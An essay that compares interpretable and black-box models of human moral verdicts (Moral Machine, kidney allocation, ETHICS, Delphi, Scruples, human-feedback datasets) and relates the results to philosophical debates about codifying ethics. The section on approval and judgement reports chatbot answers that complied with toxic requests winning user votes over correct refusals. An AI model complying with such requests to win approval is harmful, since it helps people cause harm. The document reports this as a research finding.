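
The rule that humans come before animals improved the model overall, but it made the predictions worse when the human was a criminal, because players were much less willing to save a criminal from the car at an animal's expense. The researchers therefore added a separate term for choices between criminals and animals. Holists about moral reasons, who think that a feature can count differently depending on which other features are present, would expect such exceptions.

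Exploring 15 million choices will turn up some patterns that arise by chance, so Agrawal and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments on about 2,000 new participants. In one, people chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the other humans, in every combination of lane and signal, but still saved him in 63% to 78% of cases. Moral Machine players had chosen criminals over dogs only 37% to 56% of the time, so the exception is reliable but its size depends on who is answering.

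Children who crossed illegally were another exception. When a boy was crossing illegally in front of the car, 64% of Moral Machine players saved him rather than an old man. When an adult stood beside each of them, 52% saved the boy's side. The choice model predicts the same split in both dilemmas, because the same adult adds the same amount to both sides. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that players excused a child who didn't know better but not an adult.

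The follow-up experiment is less convincing than the paper suggests. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, but the supplementary table gives the boy's side 71% with the adult and 64% without, the reverse of both the Moral Machine pattern and the paper's description. Either the column headings are swapped or the experiment found the opposite effect.

The last experiment used crossings with no signal. When the car was heading for a woman, with a man in the other lane, 55% of participants saved her, close to the 50% average of the rates when she was crossing legally and illegally. When it was heading for a man, only 14% saved him, compared with an average of 25%. Participants seem to have given the benefit of the doubt to women but not to men, and the same pattern held for athletes and large people. The results matched all eight of the researchers' predictions for this experiment.

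### What 1.2 points could hide

The 80.4% in the table is the accuracy of a lookup that predicts the most common answer to each dilemma and is graded on those same answers. It is always right about a dilemma that only one person answered. If three people answer by tossing a coin, their most common answer matches 75% of their answers on average. The real noise ceiling is therefore lower than 80.4%. It can't be much below 76.8%, because the network reached that figure on new dilemmas. Between about 20% and 23% of answers differ from the majority verdict, and no model could predict them from these features.

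If noise is a uniform 20%, then by the noise formula from the theory section, a model loses 0.6 points of accuracy for each additional dilemma in every 100 on which it departs from the majority verdict. The 1.2-point gap therefore means that the hybrid departs from the majority verdict on about two more dilemmas in every 100 than the network does. At 23% noise, the difference would be 2.2.

But people's moral choices are less consistent in hard cases than in easy ones. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 participants, people departed from their own usual choice in 12% to 14% of answers to three hard comparisons and in 1% or less of answers to three easy ones. Only five participants never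 changed their choices. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, which suggests that the changes came from close calls rather than carelessness.

If players split 55 to 45, a model that picks the less popular side loses ten points of accuracy on that dilemma. If they split 95 to 5, it loses 90. A gap of 1.2 points could come from picking the less popular side in 12% of all dilemmas, if players split 55 to 45 on those, or in 1.3%, if they split 95 to 5. In the five dilemmas where the hybrid disagreed most with the network, the players' split ranged from 63–37 to about 80–20. If its other mistakes were like these, the hybrid got between two and five more dilemmas in 100 wrong than the network. A few of those could be cases most people find obvious, such as saving a person rather than a cat.

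### Counting the weights

The final readable model matches the network's accuracy to within a tenth of a point. It has 211 weights, made up of the original 22 plus 21 groups of nine. Three of the nine weights in each group are differences between two others (apart from rounding), so 148 weights would give the same predictions. That is far fewer than the network has, and only a handful apply to any one dilemma, so a person could work out a prediction with a calculator.

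The whole model is harder to understand because its weights have to be read together. The utilities of a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are almost equal because most of the preference for humans is in a separate term for humans against animals, which has a weight of 1.034. In the same group, the term for humans who are crossing legally has a weight of −0.653, which cancels part of the general bonus of 1.115 for crossing legally. Players still favoured people who obeyed the signal, but less strongly when the other side contained only animals.

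A reader who prefers a smaller model could use the one from round 1, which has 28 weights and is 0.8 points less accurate than the final one. As with the prototype networks for birds, a much smaller model keeps most of the accuracy, and the last point or so requires many special cases.

The choice of features matters much more than the number of weights. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a standard automatic method, which started with the hybrid's features and all their two-way and three-way combinations, then discarded those that made no clear difference. The resulting model had 181 features and was 75.8% accurate, slightly below the 28-weight model. "Humans against animals" depends on every character in the picture at once, so the researchers estimate that a method that builds it from single characters would need combinations of at least twenty.

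### A transformer for the same task

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a two-layer transformer on a different part of the Moral Machine data. It has about 104,000 weights and was 77.1% accurate on 1.7 million held-out scenarios. A three-layer version reached 77.5%. These figures aren't comparable with the 76.8% above because accuracy depends on the subset of data used. In the earlier analysis of 12.5 million choices, the same kind of small network scored 77.4%, and a choice model with the six contrasts scored 77.1%. The results don't suggest that thirty times as many weights improved the predictions.

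Goel and colleagues call the model interpretable because it is small enough to study, though nobody could follow all 104,000 of its weights. They measured how much each character changed the model's choices in 20,000 artificial scenarios. A pregnant woman raised the probability of saving her side by 12 percentage points, and a criminal lowered it by 10. They found 45 units in one layer that seemed to compute a moral score, but removing them lowered the model's agreement with that score only from 92.1% to 90.8%.

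The 92.1% agreement is more informative than the circuit. Goel and colleagues worked out one weight per character from the transformer's choices between pairs of characters, then added up the weights for each side. The sums agreed with the transformer's verdicts on 92% of real scenarios, while always picking the more common side would have scored 78%. Most of what the transformer learned is therefore close to the "utilitarian" model, which gives each character a fixed value.

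### Kidneys, one person at a time

The Moral Machine models predict a crowd's choices, so disagreement between players counts as noise. Cousins and colleagues instead fitted a separate model to each person in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney data, which has a few hundred choices per person. In Study One, participants saw each patient's number of dependents, expected years of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. Study Two used five features, including years on the waiting list and obesity.

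Their own model passes each feature through a curve that never changes direction but can include sudden steps, then adds up the differences between the two patients. The curves can also depend on one other feature, so the model is close to an additive model with a few pair terms. The table gives the average percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) |
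|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90 | 90 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87 | 84 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 |

Black boxes are less accurate here because a few hundred choices per person are too little data for them to use their flexibility. A weighted sum of four or five features is nearly as accurate as any other model. The 90% accuracy is also much higher than the Moral Machine's 77%, probably in part because disagreement between people doesn't affect these models.

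Here too, models with similar accuracy can describe a person's decisions differently. For one participant in Study One, the two-step model was 78% accurate and logistic regression 76%. The regression showed that dependents and drinking mattered most to this person. The two-step model also showed that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents. A hospital that wanted to apply this person's policy would make different decisions depending on which model it used.

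Neither the kidney studies nor the Moral Machine let people decline to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares people's choices with those of language models, adds a third option such as tossing a coin. Without that option, someone who thinks two patients have equal claims must pick one, and a model fitted to the choices treats the pick as a preference.

### Features that the experimenters chose

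Agrawal and colleagues cite Rudin and take their result as support for her. They write that, given structured features, there is "not necessarily a tradeoff" between accuracy and interpretability. This is true of their data, but the data came from a game whose designers had already decided what could matter. The designers chose the twenty characters and generated the dilemmas by varying a few things at a time. The six contrasts that the researchers added in round 1 were the designers' own, though nobody had shown players the list. Because the designers had used short rules to generate the dilemmas, a short rule was likely to do well.

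The evidence for this objection is mixed. In the earlier analysis, the designers' six contrasts closed 0.8 points of a 1.1-point gap with the network. In the larger dataset, they closed only 0.4 points of a 1.2-point gap, and the rest of the gap came from contrasts and exceptions nobody had deliberately built in. Adding the six contrasts to the network's inputs helped it on small datasets but made no difference on large ones, so the network could construct them itself given enough data.

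A table of features doesn't guarantee that a simple sum will work. Players' judgements could have resembled parity, with each character's importance reversing whenever another appeared. The hybrid would then have done little better than guessing, and the network could have been much more accurate. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated Moral Machine players and found that neural networks beat the standard statistical model when the players broke its assumptions. Real players mostly didn't behave that way. To a good approximation, they added up the characters and made exceptions, which is a finding about people because the design alone couldn't have produced it.

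The design limits how far the finding generalizes. A Moral Machine player sees an icon labelled as a criminal and doesn't have to ask what the person did, whether the conviction was fair, or how anyone in the car could know. The experimenters supplied the features, so the models learned only the decision rule. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, which put people in the driver's seat of a simulated car, warns that moral judgement depends heavily on context and that a system for one setting should rely on decisions people made in that setting.

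Letting people name the features themselves would be a fairer test. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews that began by asking people, without prompting, what should count when a hospital allocates a kidney. But the interviewers then chose two of the features each person had mentioned and wrote a comparison between patients who differed only in those two. The data that Cousins and colleagues used record how much each patient drank but not why.

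## Moral judgements about situations described in words

Outside experiments, situations don't come with labels for details such as who is a criminal. People hear a story, work out which details matter and then reach a verdict, so a program that predicts verdicts from text has to do both. For example, most people think it is fine to pick up a penny from the street but wrong to take cash from a wallet lying there. The two descriptions differ by a few words, and the program is given no variable for whether the owner could get the money back.

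### Clear cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses the penny and the wallet as an example and introduces the ETHICS dataset. The dataset has more than 130,000 situations in five parts: justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Online workers wrote most of them in sets of situations that differ by a few words. In one pair, a woman gets too much change from a clerk and either knowingly leaves with it or returns it at once. Another set gives excuses for refusing to walk a dog. The excuse that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago counts as reasonable, but the excuse that the neighbours don't walk theirs does not.

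The researchers wanted only clear cases, so they had other workers relabel the situations and discarded those on which people disagreed. The commonsense part also includes longer stories from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, but only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

The table gives the percentage each model got right. For justice, duties and virtues, a model scores only if it gets every situation in a related set right, so guessing averages 24.2% over the five parts. For the hard test, a filter removed many cases that a model could get right from superficial cues.

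| Model | Commonsense, ordinary test | Commonsense, hard test | Average of five parts, ordinary test | Average of five parts, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Word averaging | 62.9 | 44.0 | 33.5 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3, a few examples in the prompt | 73.3 | 66.0 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 86.5 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90.4 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 44.1 |
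| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 85.1 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 47.9 |

Word averaging is the closest to a readable model in this comparison. It replaces each word with a fixed list of numbers and averages the lists, ignoring word order. If the last step is linear, each word shifts the verdict by a fixed amount that a person could look up. On the ordinary commonsense test, word averaging was 27.5 points less accurate than RoBERTa.

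Adding up words fails on excuses because whether an excuse is good depends on the request. A recent walk excuses someone from walking the dog but not from feeding it, and a model that gives "walked" one fixed weight can't express this. Natural language inference has the same difficulty. Word averaging got 18.2% of the sets about duties right and ALBERT got 64.1%. If each model's errors within a set were independent, these scores would correspond to getting about 65% and 89% of single situations right.

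The 27.5-point gap probably overstates the accuracy lost by using a readable model, because Hendrycks and colleagues tried only one. According to the noise formula, removing disputed cases also makes a gap look wider than it would on the mix of clear and disputed cases that people meet in life.

All the networks in the table are from 2020 or earlier. Language models have since improved so much on other text tasks that these scores are outdated and show only the minimum a black box can achieve. But a high score from a newer model would be hard to interpret, because its training data may have included the answers. ETHICS is on a public website, and its longer stories come from a public forum where the verdicts appear beside them. Stories written after the model's training would be a better test.

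Even a perfect score would also have limited meaning, because the labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Annotators in India agreed with the commonsense test's labels 93.9% of the time. A model that scored 97% would predict those labels better than the Indian annotators did, but that alone wouldn't make it a better moral judge.

### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that gives a moral verdict on any situation a user types in. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the preprint that introduced it, describes its training data as 1.7 million judgements on everyday situations, drawn from earlier datasets that crowdworkers had labelled, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues note that millions of people already use the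 output of chatbots to help them make decisions.

The best-known figure for Delphi comes from the title of a press report in Discover, *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. The word "dilemmas" is too strong, since at least some of the training data came from a collection that excludes them.

Some of the judgements aren't moral. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the preprint, points out that Delphi calls it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and tells Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Such cases can inflate an accuracy figure. If a fifth of the test cases were of this kind and the model got them all right, an overall score of 90% would mean 87.5% on the moral ones. *A Word on Machine Ethics* also doubts that anybody could say what a representative sample of moral situations would contain.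 Without such a sample, a score of 90% applies only to the cases that were collected.

Delphi's handling of context is more impressive than its average accuracy. According to Discover, it judges that ignoring a phone call from the boss is bad, and still bad "during workdays", but justifiable "if I'm in a meeting". A model that adds up a weight for each word couldn't confine that excuse to phone calls. Delphi does worse with unlawful acts. Jiang and colleagues say that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, though an emergency might. Writing these verdicts as rules would take a list of excuses for each kind of act, and each list might be very long. Delphi's accuracy doesn't show how long, because nobody fitted such lists to the same data for comparison.

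### Quarrels on Reddit

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) keeps the disagreement that ETHICS removed. It collects 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the author, the other person, everybody or nobody was in the wrong, or say they need more information. In one story, the author opens the door to an insurance salesman, says "Sorry, not interested" before he can speak, and shuts it. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters blamed the salesman. A rule against interrupting people would give the wrong verdict here unless it made an exception for uninvited callers.

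Lourie and colleagues also built 10,000 simpler problems, which they call dilemmas, by pairing short descriptions of actions from the stories. For each pair, five online workers said which action was less ethical. In one case, all five thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

No model could match these labels perfectly, because each label comes from a small sample of a divided community. Suppose 60% of all readers would blame the author and 40% the other person, and eight readers vote. There is a 17% chance that most of the eight will blame the other person and a 23% chance of a tie. Lourie and colleagues therefore used the recorded votes to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the expected score of a predictor that knows exactly what share of the community holds each view but not who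 will vote.

The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

| Model | Stories, five verdicts | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 16.1 | 34.2 |
| Logistic regression on words and word sequences | 19.2 | 64.3 |
| Best naive Bayes model | 22.9 | – |
| BERT | 21.6 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa | 30.5 | 74.6 |
| RoBERTa, trained on full vote counts | 30.2 | 78.3 |
| People | 49.0 | 80.4 |
| Estimated noise ceiling | 70.7 | 84.6 |

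On the pairs, the readable regression is 14 points less accurate than the best network. The ceiling implies that about 15% of the labels differ from what the whole community would say. By the noise formula, the regression therefore disagrees with the community on about 20 more pairs in every 100 than the network does. This gap is far wider than the 1.2-point gap in the Moral Machine data.

A few strongly predictive words can't close the gap. Lourie and colleagues listed the verbs most strongly linked to an action being the worse or the less bad of its pair. Actions with "ruining" were the worse of their pair in 92 of 110 cases, and actions with "lying" in 132 of 180. But the seven strongest verbs appear in only about 2% of the actions. The most common verb, "wanting", appears in 14% and was in the worse action 43% of the time, so the judgement depends on what the person wanted.

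The comparison on full stories is less trustworthy. Lourie and colleagues also scored the models with cross-entropy, a penalty that falls as a model gives more probability to the verdicts that voters chose. Giving each of the five verdicts a 20% chance yields a penalty of 1.609, and every simple model scored exactly that. A model that quoted the forum's overall vote shares for every story should score about 1.13, if the typical story splits like the votes as a whole. Something must have gone wrong in fitting or adjusting the simple models, which left the kind of weak baseline that Rudin complains about. RoBERTa's best penalty was 1.03, only a little better than quoting the overall shares, and the estimated best possible penalty was 0.74, so neither kind of model predicted the verdicts on these stories well in 2020.

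### Preferences compressed into written principles

The closest anyone in this literature comes to codification is a method that starts with people's choices and searches for a short list of written principles that reproduces them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, state the problem as

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

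Here $p_o$ are people's original choices between pairs of chatbot answers, $c$ is a list of at most $n$ principles in plain English (a "constitution"), and $p_M(c)$ are the choices a language model $M$ makes when told to follow the list. Agreement is the percentage of the model's choices that match people's.

To build the list, a language model looks at one pair at a time and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether the principle favours the first answer, the second or neither. The program discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong ones, and keeps the top five.

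The table shows how often the choices matched.

| Data | Model with written principles (%) | Same model without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three invented rules, 30 pairs | 86.7 | 37.8 |
| AlpacaEval, 65 test pairs | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| AlpacaEval with every choice reversed | 66.4 | 26.9 |
| PRISM, people from one region, 30 pairs | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| PRISM, people from another region, 80 pairs | 61.5 | 57.1 |

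AlpacaEval is a set of chatbot answers that four people compared, and PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial subjects with people from many countries. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o scored about four points lower with the principles than without them, a difference of fewer than three of the 65 test pairs. A reward model (a network that predicts which answer people will prefer) fine-tuned on the same few examples scored 69.2%. Findeis and colleagues expect that a reward model trained on much more data might beat their method.

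The comparison doesn't show how much the list contributes, because the model applying it already had similar preferences. Reversing every choice was meant to test the list's contribution. GPT-4o with the principles matched 66.4% of the reversed choices, but reversing its ordinary answers would have matched 72.3%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles push the model into an "opposite persona", so the list may add little more than an instruction to pick the worse answer.

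The invented rules test the method itself. They were to prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Three short sentences describe these choices completely, but the method, using the older and weaker model GPT-3.5 for this test, reproduced only 86.7% of them on the same pairs from which it had written its principles. So when a list of principles misses some of people's real choices, a short statement of their preferences may still exist that the method failed to find.

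Many of the recovered principles have nothing to do with ethics. When Findeis and colleagues tested candidate principles on 13,000 pairs, "select the response that provides a numbered list" predicted 73% of the AlpacaEval choices to which it applied. A principle favoring overly long answers was right 57% to 58% of the time on two other datasets. The method found moral content in Anthropic's harmlessness data, where people picked the less harmful of two answers. Every list of principles it produced from 100 such pairs included one against promoting illegal acts.

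A person can read the list but can't see how GPT-4o applies it when deciding which of two answers is more polite or more harmful. Rules over questions that a language model answers have the same limitation. Findeis and colleagues also warn that quite different lists may fit equally well, which is another example of the Rashomon effect.

### Thirty-two readable features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy gap more directly in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, using seven datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, to focus on taste and values.

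Their program turns each answer into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active units, then compresses the difference into 32 features. On average, only four are active for any pair. A language model looks at pairs with a high value on a feature and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". The prediction is a weighted sum:

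$$\Pr(\text{people prefer A})=\sigma\Big(\alpha+\sum_{j=1}^{32}\beta_j z_j\Big)$$

The feature $z_j$ is positive when answer A shows the quality more and negative when B does, $\beta_j$ is its weight, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability.

The average AUC with the 32 features was 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model that the researchers fine-tuned from a language model with three billion weights. The 32 features recover about two thirds of the black box's improvement over guessing. The gap of 0.094 is about five times the gap between the EBM and the leading foundation model on tabular classification. A reward model with eight billion weights was no better on the datasets the researchers tried, so 0.766 may be close to the noise ceiling.

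The features scored 0.672, but a person who scored answers by the features' written descriptions alone would probably predict less well. Movva and colleagues tested each description by having another language model apply it to new pairs and checking whether the results correlated with the feature. On average, only about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed, and the mean correlation was 0.33.

The features do capture some of people's reasons. One of the datasets, Community Alignment, includes explanations that people wrote for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

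These preferences are also only partly moral. Across the datasets, directness and structured formatting raised an answer's chance of winning, but other features are closer to ethics. In Anthropic's data, helping with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 percentage points. In PRISM, refusing to express an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14 points, and asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8. People wanted answers to engage with these topics with some balance, which would be hard to state as a rule about either feature alone.

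As in the asthma example, one weight could badly mislead a reader. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the people choosing described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Someone who copied the weight into a moral code would record hostility to the environment, when people had only objected to irrelevant answers.

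### Spotting what matters and weighing it

A readable model can lose accuracy because it misses relevant facts or because it combines the facts too simply. Human ratings could separate the two causes. One group of people rates each story for harm, intent and similar factors, and another group gives verdicts. Researchers then train three models to predict the verdicts: an additive model and a flexible network that use the ratings, and a language model that uses the raw text. If the additive model scored 80%, the network 81% and the language model 88% (invented figures), simple weighing would account for one point of lost accuracy, and facts missing from the ratings would account for about seven.

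Someone who already condemns an act may rate it as more harmful or more deliberate for that reason, so the ratings would contain the verdict they are supposed to explain, much like leakage in concept models. Using separate groups for ratings and verdicts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the raters also have opinions about the story.

*Contextualized moral inference* (2020), which has a related design, converts moral vignettes into five kinds of features, including embeddings that take context into account, the main verb alone, moral sentiment and emotional ratings. It tests each kind with four classifiers on three datasets, which can show which kind predicts verdicts best. But a program derives the features from the words of the vignette, so if emotional ratings predict verdicts poorly, the reason could be that emotion matters little or that the program misjudged it. Distinguishing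 these explanations would require people who understood the story to rate the act itself.

The other evidence is indirect and mostly points to missing facts. Simple weighing lost little accuracy when the Moral Machine supplied the features. In *Scruples*, the best network came within about two points of people on short pairs of actions but was more than 18 points behind on whole stories. Lourie and colleagues think the trouble lies more in understanding complicated stories than in basic ethical judgement. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, because the stories have five possible verdicts, some of them rare, and the votes come from Reddit readers instead of vetted workers.

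The gap in the human-feedback results can be split roughly into two parts. Movva and colleagues report that their 32 features keep 84% of what the full embeddings achieve above chance, which implies an AUC of about 0.70 for the embeddings. Reducing the embeddings to a few describable features therefore loses about 0.03. The remaining 0.06 is the difference between a weighted sum of embeddings and a network that processes the text directly. This larger part could come from details that the embeddings leave out or from combinations that a weighted sum can't express, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them.

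### Approval and good judgement

Accuracy in all these studies means agreement with the people who supplied the labels, and those people sometimes chose badly. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that the losing answer had often correctly refused a toxic request, while the winning answer complied.

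They then trained one reward model on the original LMArena votes and others after reversing up to 1,000 of these choices. On a separate safety test, where guessing scores 25%, the first model scored 8.9% and the model with 1,000 reversals scored 46.2%. Scores on other qualities, such as maths, hardly changed. The model became better at judging safety even though its training data matched LMArena users' choices less closely.

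One crowd can also approve of a feature that another disapproves of. For example, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. A model or a short list of principles fitted to a mixture of these crowds would predict an average that may not match anyone's judgement.

A model can also agree with people on most test cases and still make absurd judgements about cases the test doesn't include. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa to score how pleasant a situation is, and it ranked 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs in the same order as people did. But it rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident.

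## What each result would mean for codifying ethics

Philosophers who doubt that ethics can be written as rules do so for different reasons. An accuracy gap between readable rules and black boxes can support one of these reasons and have no bearing on another.

### What the philosophers claim

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes a kind person as noticing when a situation calls for kindness, and he compares this to perception. Sometimes an action would upset one person although another has a right to it, and a kind person can tell when the right matters more. So a kind person also needs a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. McDowell concludes that the virtues are all aspects of a single ability to recognise what situations require.

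He thinks nobody could turn that ability into a code. However thoughtful the code, applying it mechanically would sooner or later give an answer that seemed wrong to its author, even if she had not changed her mind. He agrees with Aristotle that the best general statements about how to behave are true only for the most part.

Dancy's objection is based on holism about reasons, which he defends in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*. Holism is the view that a fact can be a reason for something in one case, no reason in another, and a reason against it in a third. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. Similarly, illegality usually counts against an act, but can count in its favour if the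 law meddles in private life and breaking it would be a protest. In the version of particularism that Dancy thinks most defensible, there may be some moral principles, but moral thought doesn't depend on them.

W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, accepted principles about single reasons. He listed duties that always count for something, including keeping promises, being just and not causing harm. Breaking a promise, for instance, always makes an act worse to some degree. But the duties can conflict, as when only an unjust act would save Holland from flooding. Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless rules about what to do overall, and left the weighing to judgement.

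Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that moral words must follow some pattern in the facts. In their example, we learn that somebody broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, then return to the first verdict when we hear that many more people died as a result. A weighted sum can produce these reversals, even though they look like holism. If a broken promise is worth −1, a life saved +5 and each death −5, the total goes from −1 to 4 and then, after three deaths, to −11. The verdict reverses twice although no weight changes, so to support holism Dancy needs cases in which a weight itself changes sign.

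In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge combine holism with principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). They argue that nobody could reliably acquire moral knowledge unless morality had a pattern, with a limited number of facts that can be reasons and a limited number of conditions that can cancel them. On their view, ordinary moral knowledge relies on default principles, such as "lying is wrong, other things being equal", while practical wisdom, which extends to any new situation, relies on principles with all the exceptions filled in. Mark Schroeder and others reply that McKeever and Ridge exaggerate how far anyone's wisdom extends.

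### When short rules match people's verdicts

If a page of rules predicted people's moral verdicts as well as the best black box, it would be a compact statement of those verdicts. The readable choice model for the Moral Machine very nearly matches the best black box. Such a result would be informative because the verdicts might have followed a pattern that nobody could state briefly in the available terms. But people may not decide by those rules, and the rules may not be morally correct.

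McDowell's argument about how people decide comes from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then 1,004 and 1,008. Two rules fit his first 500 answers equally well: "add 2", and a rule that switches to adding 4 after 1,000. Asking him doesn't help, since he may sincerely say that he is adding 2 each time. In the same way, many sets of moral rules fit any finite collection of verdicts but disagree about the next case.

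A person's feeling that she simply sees the right answer doesn't settle whether moral judgement follows rules, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate notes that a person can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern grammar. She might follow moral rules in the same way, without being able to state them.

McDowell's account of courage also shows how little verdicts can reveal about the reasoning behind them. He says that a courageous person doesn't weigh the danger against her reason for staying. Instead, that reason "silences" the danger, which stops being a reason to leave. Suppose her reason for staying is worth 5 and the danger −3. The total is 2 if she weighs them and 5 if the danger is silenced. She stays either way, so if McDowell is right, an additive model would predict her choice correctly but misdescribe her thinking. The two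 accounts give different verdicts only in special cases, such as when she has another reason to leave, also worth −3, that isn't silenced. Weighing then gives −1, so she leaves, while silencing gives 2, so she stays.

Whether the rules are correct is a separate question. Philosophers distinguish standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide. In the survey's stock market example, "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but doesn't help anyone choose shares, while "have a diversified portfolio" is a useful guide. A rule fitted to people's verdicts may be neither. For example, the Moral Machine model includes a term for how players treated fat people compared with fit ones. The term helps predict players' choices, but few people would want it in a moral code.

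Someone who fits a model to a crowd's verdicts also has to treat disagreement as noise. McDowell, by contrast, thinks that when someone has run out of arguments and can only say "But don't you see?", she may be right and the other person may be missing something. If four people out of five fail to notice what matters, the fifth person's insight counts as an error, and a model scores higher by agreeing with the majority.

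McDowell could object that ordinary people's verdicts are the wrong data, because he is writing about virtuous people. But he also says that no "reasonably adult moral outlook" can be codified, and many of the people in these studies must have one. Because his claim is about one person's outlook, models fitted to individuals, such as those for kidney patients, test it more directly than models of a crowd.

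An accurate set of rules may also make most of its errors in the cases where people need advice. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 cases are plain and 50 are hard. Rules that get every plain case right and half the hard ones are 97.5% accurate, but they do no better than a coin toss on the hard cases. Aristotle would expect this, since he thought general statements hold only for the most part, so a high average score can't refute him or McDowell.

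Researchers could better test McDowell's claim by fixing the rules in advance and looking for new cases in which they conflict with a person's verdict. They would then show her each conflict and ask her to reconsider. If she usually changed her verdict, the rules would have captured her outlook better than her first answers did. If she usually kept it, and had not changed her mind about anything else, the rules would have failed in the way McDowell describes. A finite number of tests can't show that such failures are inevitable, but a long search that found none would count heavily against his claim.

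### Reversals as interaction terms

Dancy's example of the unjust law is easy to write as a formula. Let $L$ be 1 if an act breaks the law and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be 1 if the law is one that people ought to protest against. The contribution of lawbreaking to the act's score could be

$$v=-2L+3LU$$

Breaking an ordinary law contributes −2. Breaking an unjust law contributes −2 + 3 = 1, so lawbreaking then counts in the act's favour. The product $LU$ is an interaction term, like the EBM's pair terms. Without it, lawbreaking would have to contribute the same amount in both cases.

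Some reversals need more than pairs. Dancy imagines a generalist, someone who believes that moral thought depends on principles, defending the rule that a promise is always a reason to act. A critic points out that a promise to do something immoral is no reason, so the generalist adds "and the act isn't immoral". The critic then mentions promises made under duress, and the rule grows again. With $P$ for a promise, $M$ for immoral content and $D$ for duress, the rule is

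$$v=P(1-M)(1-D)=P-PM-PD+PMD$$

A model limited to pairs would drop the last term. For an immoral promise made under duress, it would give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which makes the promise a reason not to do the act, although under the rule it is no reason either way.

A rule with $k$ exceptions needs $2^k$ terms when written as a sum but only $k$ clauses when written as a sentence with "unless", so ten exceptions take 1,024 terms or ten clauses. Whether Dancy's reversals are readable therefore depends on the form of the model. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that listing all three-way combinations for the Moral Machine would take more than 11,000 entries, so they looked for meaningful exceptions instead.

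So holism alone doesn't show that ethics can't be codified. McKeever and Ridge make this point with Kant. On their reading, he thought the happiness an action would bring counts in its favour only if the action is consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle, and otherwise doesn't count at all. Whether happiness counts depends on the context, as holists claim, but a rule specifies exactly how.

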